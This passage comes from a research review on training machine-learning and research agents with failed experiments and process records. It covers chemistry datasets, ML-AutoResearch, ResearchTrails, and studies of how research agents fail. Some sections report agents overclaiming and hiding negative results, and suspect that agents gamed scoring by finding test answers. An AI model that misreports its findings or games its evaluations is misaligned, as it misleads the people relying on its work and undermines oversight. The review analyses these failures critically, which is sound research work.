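The failures narrow down the conditions under which the reaction works. At pH 3, it works at 110 °C and fails at 130 °C, so the temperature limit probably lies between the two. At 110 °C, it works at pH 3 and fails at pH 5. The failure at 170 °C adds very little, because the result at 130 °C already made it likely. The most useful failures are therefore close to the boundary. Shuffling the rows would lose no information, unlike shuffling the steps of a search trace.

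The training formula shows the same problem. A classifier gives each experiment i a probability pᵢ of success, and training lowers

L = − Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If every yᵢ is 1, a model can bring the loss to zero by predicting success for everything. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) makes this point about new materials, where records of failed syntheses are scarce.

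Researchers who have data only on successes can try positive-unlabelled learning, which treats untested combinations as unknown and infers which ones would probably fail. One version assumes that a material is less likely to be possible to make if it is very different from the known successes. That may be true on average, but it counts against the most original ideas. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested another version on data with known outcomes, altered to imitate the bias of published papers. Adding inferred failures significantly improved the models. Real failures are therefore worth collecting only if they are sufficiently more useful than inferred ones.

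### The Haverford notebooks

The best-known early demonstration of training on failed experiments is a 2016 Nature paper by Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues at Haverford College. One of its lead researchers, the chemist Alexander Norquist, told the college that a paper on five compounds would describe five reactions, when there might have been a hundred in total.

The team built a database of nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work in Norquist's laboratory, including many unreported failures. Most were attempts to make templated vanadium selenites, which are crystals of vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic ingredient. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, the team described each reaction by nearly 300 properties. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible margin.

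The researchers tested the model with organic ingredients they had not used before. The conditions it recommended produced crystals 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. ChemistryViews reported that the model did just as well with ingredients less like the familiar ones. The team also turned the model into a decision tree, a kind of flowchart, and used it to form three new hypotheses about the chemistry.

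The 11-point lead doesn't measure the value of recording failures, because Norquist's group had run the original experiments and the chemists had presumably learned from many of the same failures. The result suggests that a model with a complete record can do better than people relying on memory and intuition. To find out what the failures added, the researchers would have needed a second model trained only on successes. That model would have had to be of a different kind, since a support vector machine that separates two groups needs examples of both.

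In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite the Haverford result in arguing that published papers can't teach a model when to abandon a hypothesis. But the Haverford model learned only which conditions produce crystals, which is useful to a research agent but is a different skill from deciding when to abandon a hypothesis.

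Later models have beaten chemists by a wider margin. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* used automated screening, in which machines run large numbers of reactions under systematically varied conditions. For one type of reaction, when the model's cutoff was set to find half of the successful reactions, 87.1% of its choices worked, compared with 60.8% for chemists with PhD-level training. This comparison has the same limitation as Haverford's, since it tests a model against people instead of against a model trained without failed reactions.

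### Taking the failures away

In 2022, Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues examined the effect of missing failures more directly in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*. They took experimental data that included poor results and changed the mix of outcomes to match published papers, which favour successes. The correlation between the model's predictions and the real results fell from 0.78 to 0.49, according to Bisht and colleagues, and the harm was greater when the training set was smaller.

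Published reactions also lack variety. For one type of reaction, almost 45,000 of 75,600 published examples used the same reagent. When Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues reproduced that imbalance in their training data, prediction errors rose by about 30%. Unpublished failures might therefore help partly because they cover unusual conditions. Successes under those conditions could help for the same reason.

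Chemistry World reported that even invented failures improved the model's predictions. The team assigned a yield of 0% to random combinations of reagents without testing them. Strieth-Kalthoff saw this as a sign of how much negative data matters, not as a solution.

### Failures in a chemical language model

In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (2025), Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues at IBM used a language model that reads molecules as strings of text and predicts the product of a reaction. They first trained it on 396,145 reactions from US patents.

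Their main test used reactions that attach a halogen atom, such as bromine, to a ring of carbon atoms. The difficulty is predicting where on the ring the atom will go. For each correct product, the researchers used a computer to generate wrong ones by moving the halogen to another position. These "failures" were therefore cleaner than those recorded in a lab notebook.

The model didn't learn to write the wrong products. Instead, a separate classifier learned to tell successful reactions from unsuccessful ones. During RL, this classifier scored the products that the language model proposed. The comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning on the same successes and no failures. Accuracy on the test reactions was:

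| Training successes | Fine-tuning on successes | RL with 748 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

Failures helped when successes were very scarce. Fine-tuning on only 22 successes did not improve the model, while RL raised its score by 3.7 points, or about six more correct answers out of 164. With 220 successes, simple fine-tuning beat RL by more than 5 points. Bisht and colleagues infer that RL becomes the better method somewhere between 3.4 and 34 failures per success. But both tests used the same number of failures, so the number of successes may matter more than the ratio.

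IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* described the improvement as "over 10%". This seems to compare 58.6% with the original model's 52.9%, a relative gain of 11%. But the 52.9% covers the whole collection of 552 reactions, so the difference from fine-tuning in the table is a better measure of the improvement.

Even that difference may not come entirely from the failures, because the two methods train the model differently and the RL classifier also used extra reactions from patents, both successful and unsuccessful. An RL run without the failures would have been a closer control.

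Toniato and colleagues then used real screening results, counting any reaction with a yield of 1% or less as a failure. With a tenth of the successes, RL scored 64.4% and fine-tuning 61.0% on the reactions used to choose the settings. RL's lead was smaller on the separate test reactions, where it scored 44.1% and fine-tuning 42.7%. With all the successes, RL still led by 1.4 points, but that RL model had been fine-tuned first, so it also had more training.

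*FREA* (2026) offers a better-controlled comparison between two copies of a chemical language model, both trained on the same successful reactions for the same length of time. One copy also learned to rate each real reaction above a computer-generated alternative that was meant to be unworkable. Across four sources of test reactions, this copy had an average AUROC, the chance of ranking a workable reaction above an unworkable one, of 75.2%, compared with 71.4% for the other copy (guessing would score 50%). It improved little on one of the sources, which consisted of reactions proposed by software that works backwards from a desired molecule. Each model was trained only once, so the result is preliminary.

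The experiments with the clearest controls therefore relied mainly on generated failures. Like the artificial errors in maths problems, these can help if they resemble the mistakes a model needs to avoid. But they can't include failures that nobody knows how to predict, and a laboratory's own records should be most valuable for those.

### What a notebook would have to record

*Experimental Attempts in Electronic Lab Notebooks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes Magas, in which each attempt would have its own record. The record would include the goal, any hypothesis, the text describing the run, the observations, the status, any deviation from the plan and the researcher's response. If someone had to infer a label, the record would also point to the passages that support it.

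For the invented failure at 130 °C, the record might list "brown powder" as the observation, "failed" as the status, the oven overshooting its target as the deviation, and a repeat at 110 °C as the response. A classifier could use the conditions and status alone, but an agent learning to troubleshoot would also need the deviation and response.

This is a plan for a dataset, so it can't yet show that training on such records makes agents better at troubleshooting. Magas notes that public data from notebooks remains scarce, even though electronic notebooks have become more common. One reason is that whoever keeps the record gets little in return. *Complex materials engineering via Provenance Action Graphs* (2026) found that experimenters often wrote details in a paper notebook during a synthesis, or didn't write them down at all. Entering them into a shared database took time right away, but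 the benefits depended on many other people doing the same.

Digital records have gaps too. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) warns that a notebook can store a number and the raw measurement file it came from but lose the link between them. Some conditions are never recorded because nobody notices them. According to *Building Chemistry from “Lego” Blocks*, humidity, the grade of a solvent and the temperature of the room can affect whether a crystal forms.

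### Why did the experiment fail?

These gaps matter because the same failed result can have several causes. The result is evidence about the chemistry if the hypothesis was wrong, but not if the chemist made a mistake or an instrument was broken.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a set of conditions works, and that 20% of attempts under working conditions fail because of poor technique or faulty equipment. After one failure, the chance that the conditions really do work is

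(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

A second, independent failure lowers this chance to about 4%. But if the same broken thermometer ruined both attempts, the second failure adds no information and the chance stays at 17%. A classifier that labels each attempt 0 would treat both failures as certain. It could use 0.17 as yᵢ instead if the failure rate of good conditions were known.

A reaction can also fail because of the conditions rather than the starting materials. In *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions*, Neves, Hao and colleagues (2026) revisited 11 pairs of starting materials that had previously failed to react as intended. Three of the pairs had each failed under 24 different sets of conditions, though six had failed only once. A model ranked 1,092 combinations of catalyst, base and solvent for each pair, and the team tried the top four. Ten of the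 11 pairs worked, so recording them simply as pairs that don't react, without the conditions tried, would have been wrong for nearly all of them.

Whether an experiment counts as a failure can depend on the cutoff researchers choose. Neves and colleagues required a yield above 10% for success, while Toniato and colleagues' cutoff was 1%, so a reaction with a 5% yield would be a failure only in the first dataset. An experiment can also make an unintended product, which *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* distinguishes from a reaction that doesn't happen. Recording the product and its yield avoids both problems because users can then apply their own definitions of success.

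Successes can also be uncertain. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made materials and identified them from how they scattered X-rays. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a later correction that upheld 36 of the lab's 40 reported successes and marked the other four as inconclusive.

Some errors in the labels may do little harm. *More Data in Chemistry* reports that in Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues' experiments, adding random experimental error affected the model less than removing negative results did. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a faulty instrument can spoil every reaction in a batch. If that batch tested one solvent, a model would learn to avoid that solvent.

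The chemist's next step can help separate these explanations. If she used the same equipment to run a reaction known to work and that failed too, the equipment was probably at fault. If that reaction worked, the original conditions are the more likely cause. A table of outcomes would omit this check or list it as an unrelated experiment, so the order of events matters again when the cause of a failure is in doubt.

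## Training research agents on research trajectories

Research consists largely of deciding what to try next, as when a chemist whose reaction fails unexpectedly checks her equipment by running a reaction she knows works. Records of such decisions would therefore be the most direct training data for a research agent. Two projects from 2026 built large collections of these records. In one, GPT-5 worked on hundreds of artificial machine-learning problems, and smaller models learned to imitate it. In the other, a language model read the code histories of published papers to recover the decisions people had made.

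### Hundreds of artificial research tasks

Cai and Behl had complained that research agents often learn only from final outputs. They expanded their project with a third researcher, Saeidi, and renamed it ML-AutoResearch. They began with 1,000 machine-learning topics generated by a language model. For each topic, GPT-5 proposed a task, searched Hugging Face's public collection for a suitable dataset, and wrote a baseline solution and a program to score attempts to improve on it. A GPT-5 agent then tried out each task. If the code crashed, GPT-5 either repaired it using the error message or rewrote it. The team dropped tasks that still failed after several rounds, which left 555.

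The team aimed for 256 GPT-5 runs on each task and collected about 34,000 in all. They kept 17,000 and used them to fine-tune three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The main test was MLGym, a set of 13 tasks that includes classifying images, training a small language model and playing simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. An agent starts with a mediocre solution and has 50 turns to improve it. The tasks are scored on different scales, so MLGym combines the scores into one number called AUP, the area under a performance curve. AUP, averaged over three evaluation runs, rose by 5.7% for the smallest model, 9.1% for the middle one and 5.9% for the largest.

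Those gains come from one trained copy of each model. When the team trained the two larger models three times each, the average gains were 4.4% and 4.0%. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.871 to 0.910, but the trained copies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.040, about as large as the gain.

A second test, MLAgentBench, uses different code and different scoring programs. Its scores here run from 0 to 1, averaged over five tasks:

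| Model size | Untrained, three runs | Mean | Trained, three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.103, 0, 0.200 | 0.101 |
| 8B | 0, 0.133, 0 | 0.044 | 0.425, 0.219, 0 | 0.215 |
| 14B | 0.124, 0, 0.254 | 0.126 | 0.207, 0.469, 0.584 | 0.420 |

The largest model improved in every run, while the middle-sized model still scored zero in one of its three runs. The improvement on unfamiliar code suggests that the models learned more than MLGym's file layout and submission rules. The team also found no eight-word sequence in both the training tasks and the tests, and only 6 of the 555 training tasks closely resembled a test task.

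### What the trained models did better

The untrained models mostly failed by getting stuck in editing loops, making one ineffective change after another until they ran out of turns. The trained models usually escaped these loops and failed most often by submitting work in the wrong format. Stronger commercial models rarely looped either, but they often finished with a score below the baseline.

Escaping a loop is a form of recovery, so this somewhat supports the idea that agents learn from process records how to respond when a fix fails. But the same change could come from imitating a competent agent that seldom gets into loops. Cai and Behl's first filter had already removed runs in which GPT-5 got stuck debugging and never made a valid submission.

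The numbers of valid runs show how much of the improvement was of this basic kind. With 13 tasks and three attempts at each, a model could complete at most 39. To see whether the gains depended on GPT-5, the team also trained students on runs by Qwen3-32B, a weaker teacher. The totals were:

| Model size | Untrained | Trained on Qwen3-32B's runs | Trained on GPT-5's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 21 | 23 | 38 |
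| 14B | 29 | 32 | 38 |

Training on GPT-5's runs raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average score on five of the eight tasks it already completed every time and lowered it on the other three, so much of what the model learned was how to complete tasks.

The weaker teacher still raised average AUP, by 3.0% for the 8-billion-parameter student and 3.2% for the larger one. The smaller student's gain came from a single evaluation run, in which its score rose from 1.58 to 1.75. In the other two runs, it fell from 0.63 to 0.55 and stayed at 0.85. The larger student improved in all three. Qwen3-32B supplied only 2,100 usable runs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of teacher quality from the effect of the number of examples. GPT-5 created and checked the tasks in both cases.

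Some of the scores are implausibly high. The trained 14-billion-parameter model made three attempts at CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification test. Two were valid, and its average accuracy was 66.7% with the failed attempt counted as zero, so both valid attempts must have scored 100%. The untrained model's one valid attempt scored 73%. On image captioning, the average and spread of the trained model's BLEU scores fit only if two of three attempts matched the reference captions perfectly. A fault in the scoring, or agents finding the test answers, would explain this better than a small model building a perfect captioner. No student of the weaker teacher had such scores on these two tasks.

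If GPT-5 sometimes cheated on the training tasks, the filter would have favoured those runs, since it selected for high scores. Someone would have to read the selected runs to find out whether it cheated.

### The missing comparison with finished work

The control in all these tests was the same Qwen3 model without the extra training. Cai and Behl did not train a second copy on papers, or on the final programs from GPT-5's runs, so we can't tell from their results whether the steps mattered. GPT-5 is good at choosing methods that suit a dataset, and a student model could learn much of that from its finished code. A close control would be another copy fine-tuned only on the best program from each of the 17,000 runs.

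The team did compare ways of choosing runs. Keeping only those that beat the baseline solution worked better overall than keeping everything or dropping only runs with unusually low scores. The strict filter was best or tied for best on 8 of the 13 tasks, while unfiltered data was best or tied on 3. Each task and filter has only one score, so the small differences mean little.

This result is evidence against training on every failure, though successful runs can still include mistakes that the agent fixed. The filter removes the runs in which nothing worked, which are the closest equivalent here to an unpublished study. It also removes any run in which the agent correctly concluded that its approach would not work and stopped.

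In a separate test, a 4-billion-parameter model did better when trained only on complete runs than on a larger set in which the team had cut long runs short. About 35% of the raw runs were too long to fit. The later steps may teach something that the opening steps don't, but the difference could also arise because a truncated run never includes the agent submitting its work.

Tasks like these may be more useful for practice than for imitation. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained with RL on artificial tasks with tiny datasets won 20.3% to 66.9% more medals than an SFT baseline on a set of data-science competitions.

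### Recovering decisions from code histories

*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies how people do research, rather than how GPT-5 does it. Its dataset, ResearchTrails, draws on the public code of 2022 to 2025 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

Most papers had no usable history. Of about 15,000 papers, some 5,000 had a matching code repository. Many researchers upload their code all at once when the paper comes out, so Gong and colleagues required at least five commits before publication, spread over at least 30 days. After further checks, 677 projects remained, and 599 of these, about 4% of the original papers, yielded five or more research decisions.

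A commit is usually too small to count as a decision. For example, three commits might change a model's router (the part that chooses which components handle an input), update the model's training script and plot the results, all as part of one decision to study a new router. A single commit can also contain two unrelated decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore read each history in order and classified each commit as irrelevant, supporting an earlier decision, revising one or starting a new one. It left uncertain cases open until later commits settled them. It also had to quote the code behind each decision, and a program rejected any quotation that didn't exactly match the stored code.

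About 57% of the commits were irrelevant to the research. The rest produced 13,271 decisions, with a median of 15 per project. Roughly half changed an experiment, 39% changed the method itself, and 9% were ablations, which test how much one component or setting contributes. The researchers kept 76.3% of the decisions until the end of the recorded history, replaced 12.1% and abandoned 11.5%.

One project looked for a way to adjust a trained neural network by smoothing its activation functions, the simple formulas applied throughout the network. On 6 September 2024 the team introduced a formula called SmoothReLU. Four days later they replaced it with BetaReLU, and in November with a formula that mixed BetaReLU with another curve. They also tried training on images with added noise, changed the type of noise, and eventually dropped the idea.

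These records contain real abandoned work, but they usually don't show why it was abandoned. ResearchTrails strips the outputs from researchers' notebooks and keeps only basic details of log files, such as their names. The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol also forbid it to invent motives or failed experiments. That restriction makes the dataset more trustworthy. However, a model trained on it can learn that BetaReLU replaced SmoothReLU but not which result prompted the change. The SmolLM3 dataloader story would likewise lose most of its value if it listed the repairs without the measurements.

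The share of retained decisions probably overstates how often researchers in general keep their decisions. All 599 projects ended in a paper at a leading conference, and many failed ideas never reach a commit. GPT-5.6 Sol also had to mark a decision as retained if the code contained no sign that anyone had dropped it.

### Guidance from trajectories and from final papers

Gong and colleagues compared trajectories with finished work in a test that involved no training. They asked Claude Opus 5 to read the trajectories of 19 projects and write a guide to how research proceeds, which they call a skill. They then put the guide into the prompt of another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and asked it to predict the next decision in each of 134 other projects. Opus 5 also wrote two guides for comparison, one from the same trajectories with the decisions in random order and one from final papers alone.

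GPT-5.6 Sol scored each prediction from 0 to 4. It gave up to two points for naming the right part of the project and up to two for the right kind of action, such as replacing or comparing something. The predictor saw only the first one, two or three decisions:

| Material in the prompt | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Guide from final papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
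| Guide from shuffled trajectories | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| Two similar trajectories | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| Guide from trajectories | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.62 |

The guide from ordered trajectories was best at every stage. Claude Opus 5, as a second judge, also ranked it first, with an average of 1.83 compared with 1.57 for the final-paper guide. Shuffling the order removed nearly all the benefit, so the model was not just gaining from a list of things researchers tend to try. The final-paper guide helped when the predictor had seen only one decision, but made its predictions slightly worse later.

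This is direct evidence that trajectories contain usable information that the final papers lacked, at least in the form Opus 5 extracted it. It is harder to judge how much that information is worth for research. Much of the published guide describes which type of decision usually follows which. For example, it contains a rule that if a project has data but no way to measure success, the best prediction is that the researchers will choose a measure next. If the rules conflict, the default is to predict another small change to whatever the researchers changed last. This kind of sequence can't be learned from final papers or shuffled records, but the ability to predict it is exactly what the test measures.

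The scoring also rewards predictions that match what the researchers did next, whether or not it was a good idea. A model that predicted the noisy-image experiment would get full marks, even though the team later dropped that experiment. A better experiment that the team never thought of could score zero. The scoring ignores specific choices too, so predicting a batch size of 128 gets all four points even if the researchers used 32. Predicting that the researchers would replace the tokenizer still gets two points if they actually replaced the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training.

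Even the best average, 1.62, is fairly low. When Gong and colleagues tested the judge on decisions written to be related to the real one but not match it, those averaged 2.39.

They also gave examples of how a guide might change the advice a researcher receives. With research patterns from the dataset in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol went from suggesting a remedy to suggesting a small test that would show which component needed repair. But there were only two examples, and nobody ran the suggested tests.

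### Training a model to predict the next decision

In a separate experiment, Gong and colleagues did train a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 375 examples from 125 projects, each containing the first few decisions and the one that followed. They then used a version of GRPO in which the reward was the same similarity score. The results on other projects were:

| Stage | Judged by GPT-5.6 Sol | Judged by Claude Opus 5 |
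|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| After RL | 1.51 | 1.64 |

During SFT, the model kept assigning higher probability to the real next decision, but the decisions it wrote stopped improving after the third pass through the data. RL then produced a larger gain than SFT had. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the rewards and one set of scores, which could have biased those scores, but the gain was the same size when Opus 5 did the scoring.

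No version was trained on final papers or on shuffled decisions, so the only evidence that trajectories work better than papers comes from the experiment with guides in the prompt. The trained model may have learned mainly how these annotated histories are worded and which actions are common. It also never carried out a project, so its higher score doesn't show that it became a better research agent.

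### Finding the steps that deserve credit

ResearchTrails treats every decision as an equally good example, and ML-AutoResearch does the same with the steps of a winning run, but a long project can succeed despite many poor choices. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, proposes training on the system's own records of strategies, criticisms and rejected routes. The main difficulty is working out which steps deserve credit, as it is in GRPO when each attempt gets a single score. One suggestion is to compare branches that start from the same point and end differently. The difference in outcome would give some evidence about the choice at the fork, if there were enough branches to rule out luck.

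Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryRSI*, tried to assign credit directly. Their agents develop hypotheses in four areas of the life sciences, each with a plan for testing it. Other agents compare the hypotheses without knowing where they came from. The system then traces each well-rated hypothesis back to the recorded work that contributed to it, and trains a 27-billion-parameter model with the loss

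L = − Σᵢ (ωᵢ / |Uᵢ|) Σ log p(aᵢᵤ | xᵢᵤ).

Here i denotes one agent's record, ωᵢ is the weight based on its credit, and Uᵢ is the set of tokens that helped. The inner sum runs over those tokens, where aᵢᵤ is a token and xᵢᵤ is the context before it. The method masks known failed actions, so it is loss masking with an extra weight for useful records.

After two rounds, an automated rating of the hypotheses rose from 4.86 to 5.39, with large gains in how clearly a study could prove them wrong. Zhong and colleagues also linked 6.3% of the model's hypotheses to research published after its training data ended, compared with 2.5% for GPT-6 and 2.3% for Claude Opus 5.

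The score again compares the trained model with its untrained base. AI judges assigned both the training credit and the final rating, so the model may partly have learned what such judges rate highly. A proposal's rating also can't show whether the study would work. Even so, the method has an advantage over selecting whole runs by their result, because the model can learn from a good control experiment in a project that failed.

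### How research agents fail

Whether any of this data would make a better research agent depends on what such agents now get wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) closely examined two projects based on the main questions of two papers that were not yet public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus GPUs for experiments. The two papers' authors then reviewed the results.

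The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agent ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. On the data question, it considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, often after small tests. It had about 110 hours left, but it never changed course again and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not work. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One of the reviewers, David Africa, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

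The agents had feedback that their papers were weak. They asked AI reviewers for comments many times, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started a fresh agent with no memory of the failed approach, but rarely did.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed. A repeat of the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had most of the same problems, though newer models may handle such projects better.

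Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for similar failures on a larger scale. They ran eight combinations of models and agent software on 100 tasks drawn from published science, producing 800 trajectories. Their dataset, AutoResearchEval, records which of 45 kinds of failure occurred in each trajectory. Experts developed the list by reading trajectories, and an AI judge with access to the code, data and logs then applied it to all 800. On 50 trajectories that experts had also labelled, about 85% of the failures the judge reported matched the experts' labels, and the judge found about 81% of the failures the experts had marked.

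The most common failure, in 82.5% of trajectories, was that the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. In one case, an agent compared a simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network that had barely learned anything. It wrote in its own review that this made the headline finding "uninterpretable", but its abstract still opened with the claim that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower.

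Engineering problems made up only 7.9% of recorded failures. Overclaiming while hiding negative results appeared in 78.1% of trajectories, and conclusions that the method couldn't support appeared in 77.5%. Failing to change a plan was less prominent than in the two case studies. Fei and colleagues found that stopping early, polishing a minor improvement and clinging to a failed approach together made up about 3% of failures. But they are less confident in their labels for this group, and most of their runs were much shorter than six days, averaging 92 steps.

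### Would these trajectories teach the missing skills?

ML-AutoResearch mainly helped small models avoid loops and finish their work, which are useful skills that stronger agents mostly have already. Its tasks also come with a baseline and a score, so the agent never has to decide whether its question is worth pursuing or its evidence is good enough. Selecting runs by score may even reward the habits that Fei and colleagues found.

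ResearchTrails fits the problem better because it contains more than 3,000 decisions that researchers later replaced or abandoned. But most of its tests used only the first three decisions of a project, before a hypothesis has had much time to fail. In the activation-function project, the team changed the formula repeatedly without giving up the main idea. A model could learn from this to revise a component without learning when to start again. DiscoveryRSI raises the same concern. After training, its agents developed or repaired an existing hypothesis in 91.7% of episodes, up from 77.5%.

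To learn when to change direction, a model would need records that connect a disappointing result with the decision that followed. Liu and colleagues have proposed a format that stores the hypothesis behind each dead end, how it failed and the lesson. Software fills in the record from a researcher's conversations with a coding agent. Liu and colleagues haven't trained a model on these records.

In the failure that Fei and colleagues saw most often, by contrast, the agent had already reached the right judgement but didn't act on it. Training examples in which a reviewer's objection leads to a new experiment might help. RL could also reward the agent for fixing the flaw, as Replica's judge rewards sound replications, but this would require a reviewer that can tell good work from bad. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish that their AI reviewers can do this, because both papers they rejected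 were poor.

Ordinary software might solve part of the problem without any training. Fei and colleagues suggest that the system running an agent could refuse to accept a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, though they haven't tested this. A similar check can't help an agent that never thought of a second hypothesis, since there is nothing in its work to flag. Records of human research could add the most in such cases, because they contain alternatives the agent did not think of.

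## How to compare process records with finished work fairly

Neither *ML-AutoResearch* nor Gong and colleagues compared their trained models with models trained on finished work from the same projects. Such a comparison is hard to make fair because a process record is usually many times longer than the work it led to. The two training sets therefore can't match in every respect, and the choice of what to match can determine which set produces the better model.

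### Three ways to set the budget

Suppose process records average 30,000 tokens each and finished programs average 1,500. If each model trains on 300 million tokens, that covers 10,000 records or 200,000 programs. If both models instead train on the same 10,000 problems, the programs total only 15 million tokens. A third option is to spend the same amount of money collecting each set. If a record costs $2 and a program 50 cents, $20,000 buys 10,000 records or 40,000 programs.

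To see how this can change the result, suppose that 10,000 records give a model 5 points more than 10,000 programs, and that each doubling of the number of programs adds 2 points. With k programs for every record, the records lead by

5 − 2 log₂ k

points, so the three budgets give three different results:

| Held equal | Records | Programs | Lead of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10,000 | 10,000 | +5.0 |
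| Collection cost | 10,000 | 40,000 | +1.0 |
| Tokens | 10,000 | 200,000 | −3.6 |

The lead disappears at about 5.7 programs per record. These scores are invented, but researchers can measure the real ones by training on several amounts of finished work. If the score barely rises with more programs, the choice of budget hardly matters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and found no loss in performance when the number of reasoning examples was cut from 62,562 to 15,607, though it trained only one model on each set.

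The right budget to hold equal depends on what a developer is short of. Comparing equal numbers of tokens suits a developer with plenty of data but limited computing power. Comparing equal numbers of problems suits a developer with a fixed set of projects, such as a company with a single archive. Equal cost is the natural basis for a developer deciding what to buy.

Comparing at equal cost can be misleading, though. If the finished programs come from agent runs, the developer has already paid for the records too, so equal cost is nearly the same as an equal number of problems. Public papers and code cost almost nothing, so comparing them with purchased company records at equal cost could give the finished work a far bigger advantage than four to one.

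Token counts also need a definition, because much of an agent's record is terminal output, which the model reads but normally isn't trained on. If terminal output makes up two-thirds of each record, only 100 million of 300 million tokens count towards the loss. Long records also take more computation per token than short programs. A report of the experiment should therefore give tokens read, tokens trained on and total computation.

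When both datasets cover the same number of problems, one pass through the programs takes a twentieth as many tokens as one pass through the records. The model trained on finished work may need several passes. Developers should use a separate validation set to choose each model's number of passes and its learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. Ye and colleagues used a learning rate tuned for error-free data on their retry data as well. This should have favoured the error-free model, so the success of the retry data is more convincing.

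### Keeping the other differences out

A record written by GPT-5 contains GPT-5's choice of methods as well as its mistakes, which could give process records an advantage over finished work from another source. The simplest way to remove this advantage is to take the process records and the finished work from the same runs. Qin and colleagues did this by cutting the wrong branches out of their search traces, which left the solution in the same format. If a language model tidies up the records, the same model should also rewrite the finished work. With human records, both training sets should come from the same projects.

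Agent records also teach a model how to use a particular interface. *ML-AutoResearch* acknowledges that its models' gains may come partly from familiarity with MLGym's format. It argues that familiarity can't explain all of the gains, because the models also improved on MLAgentBench and on a third test, in which an agent tunes the training of a small language model.

The interface a model uses can make a very large difference to its score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 software bugs through two programs that give a model tools. It solved 63.5% with one and 34.9% with the other. The first allowed 500 tool calls per run and the second only 100, which may explain part of the gap. A process-trained model could gain many points just from knowing which commands work.

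Researchers can present each finished program as a very short agent run that opens the file, writes the program in one edit, tests it and submits it. The model trained on finished programs then sees the commands and the submission format, as the model trained on process records does. At least one test should also use an interface that neither model saw in training.

Choosing which runs to include is harder, because a failed run leaves a process record but no finished work. In *ML-AutoResearch*, GPT-5 never beat the baseline on 195 of the 555 tasks (35%). Keeping only the runs that beat the baseline would remove all of these tasks, which are presumably the hardest. If only the finished-work set were filtered this way, the two models would train on different tasks. The main comparison should use the same successful runs for both sets, and a separate comparison can show what the failed runs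 add.

Pretraining affects both models equally if they start from the same base model, but it can hide a real effect of process records. A base model already trained on many debugging stories may gain little from more of them. Researchers can look for a hidden effect by training small models from scratch on text with a known share of corrections, as Ye and colleagues did. A null result with a large pretrained model would show only that this model didn't benefit from more process records, not that such records are useless.

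Training and test tasks can overlap even when no wording matches. The six *ML-AutoResearch* tasks that closely resembled a test task supplied less than 0.9% of the training data, so it would be easy to retrain without them and check whether the results change. The models that Gong and colleagues tested may have been trained on the published papers behind the projects whose decisions they had to predict. Testing models on projects that ended after their training data was collected would avoid that problem.

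A test can favour process records if it rewards resemblance to them, as the scores for ResearchTrails and the student programs do. Better tests measure results, such as whether a program passes hidden tests or a replication supports its claim. If an AI has to do the scoring, it shouldn't be the one that selected the training data or supplied the rewards.

### Equal computation during the test

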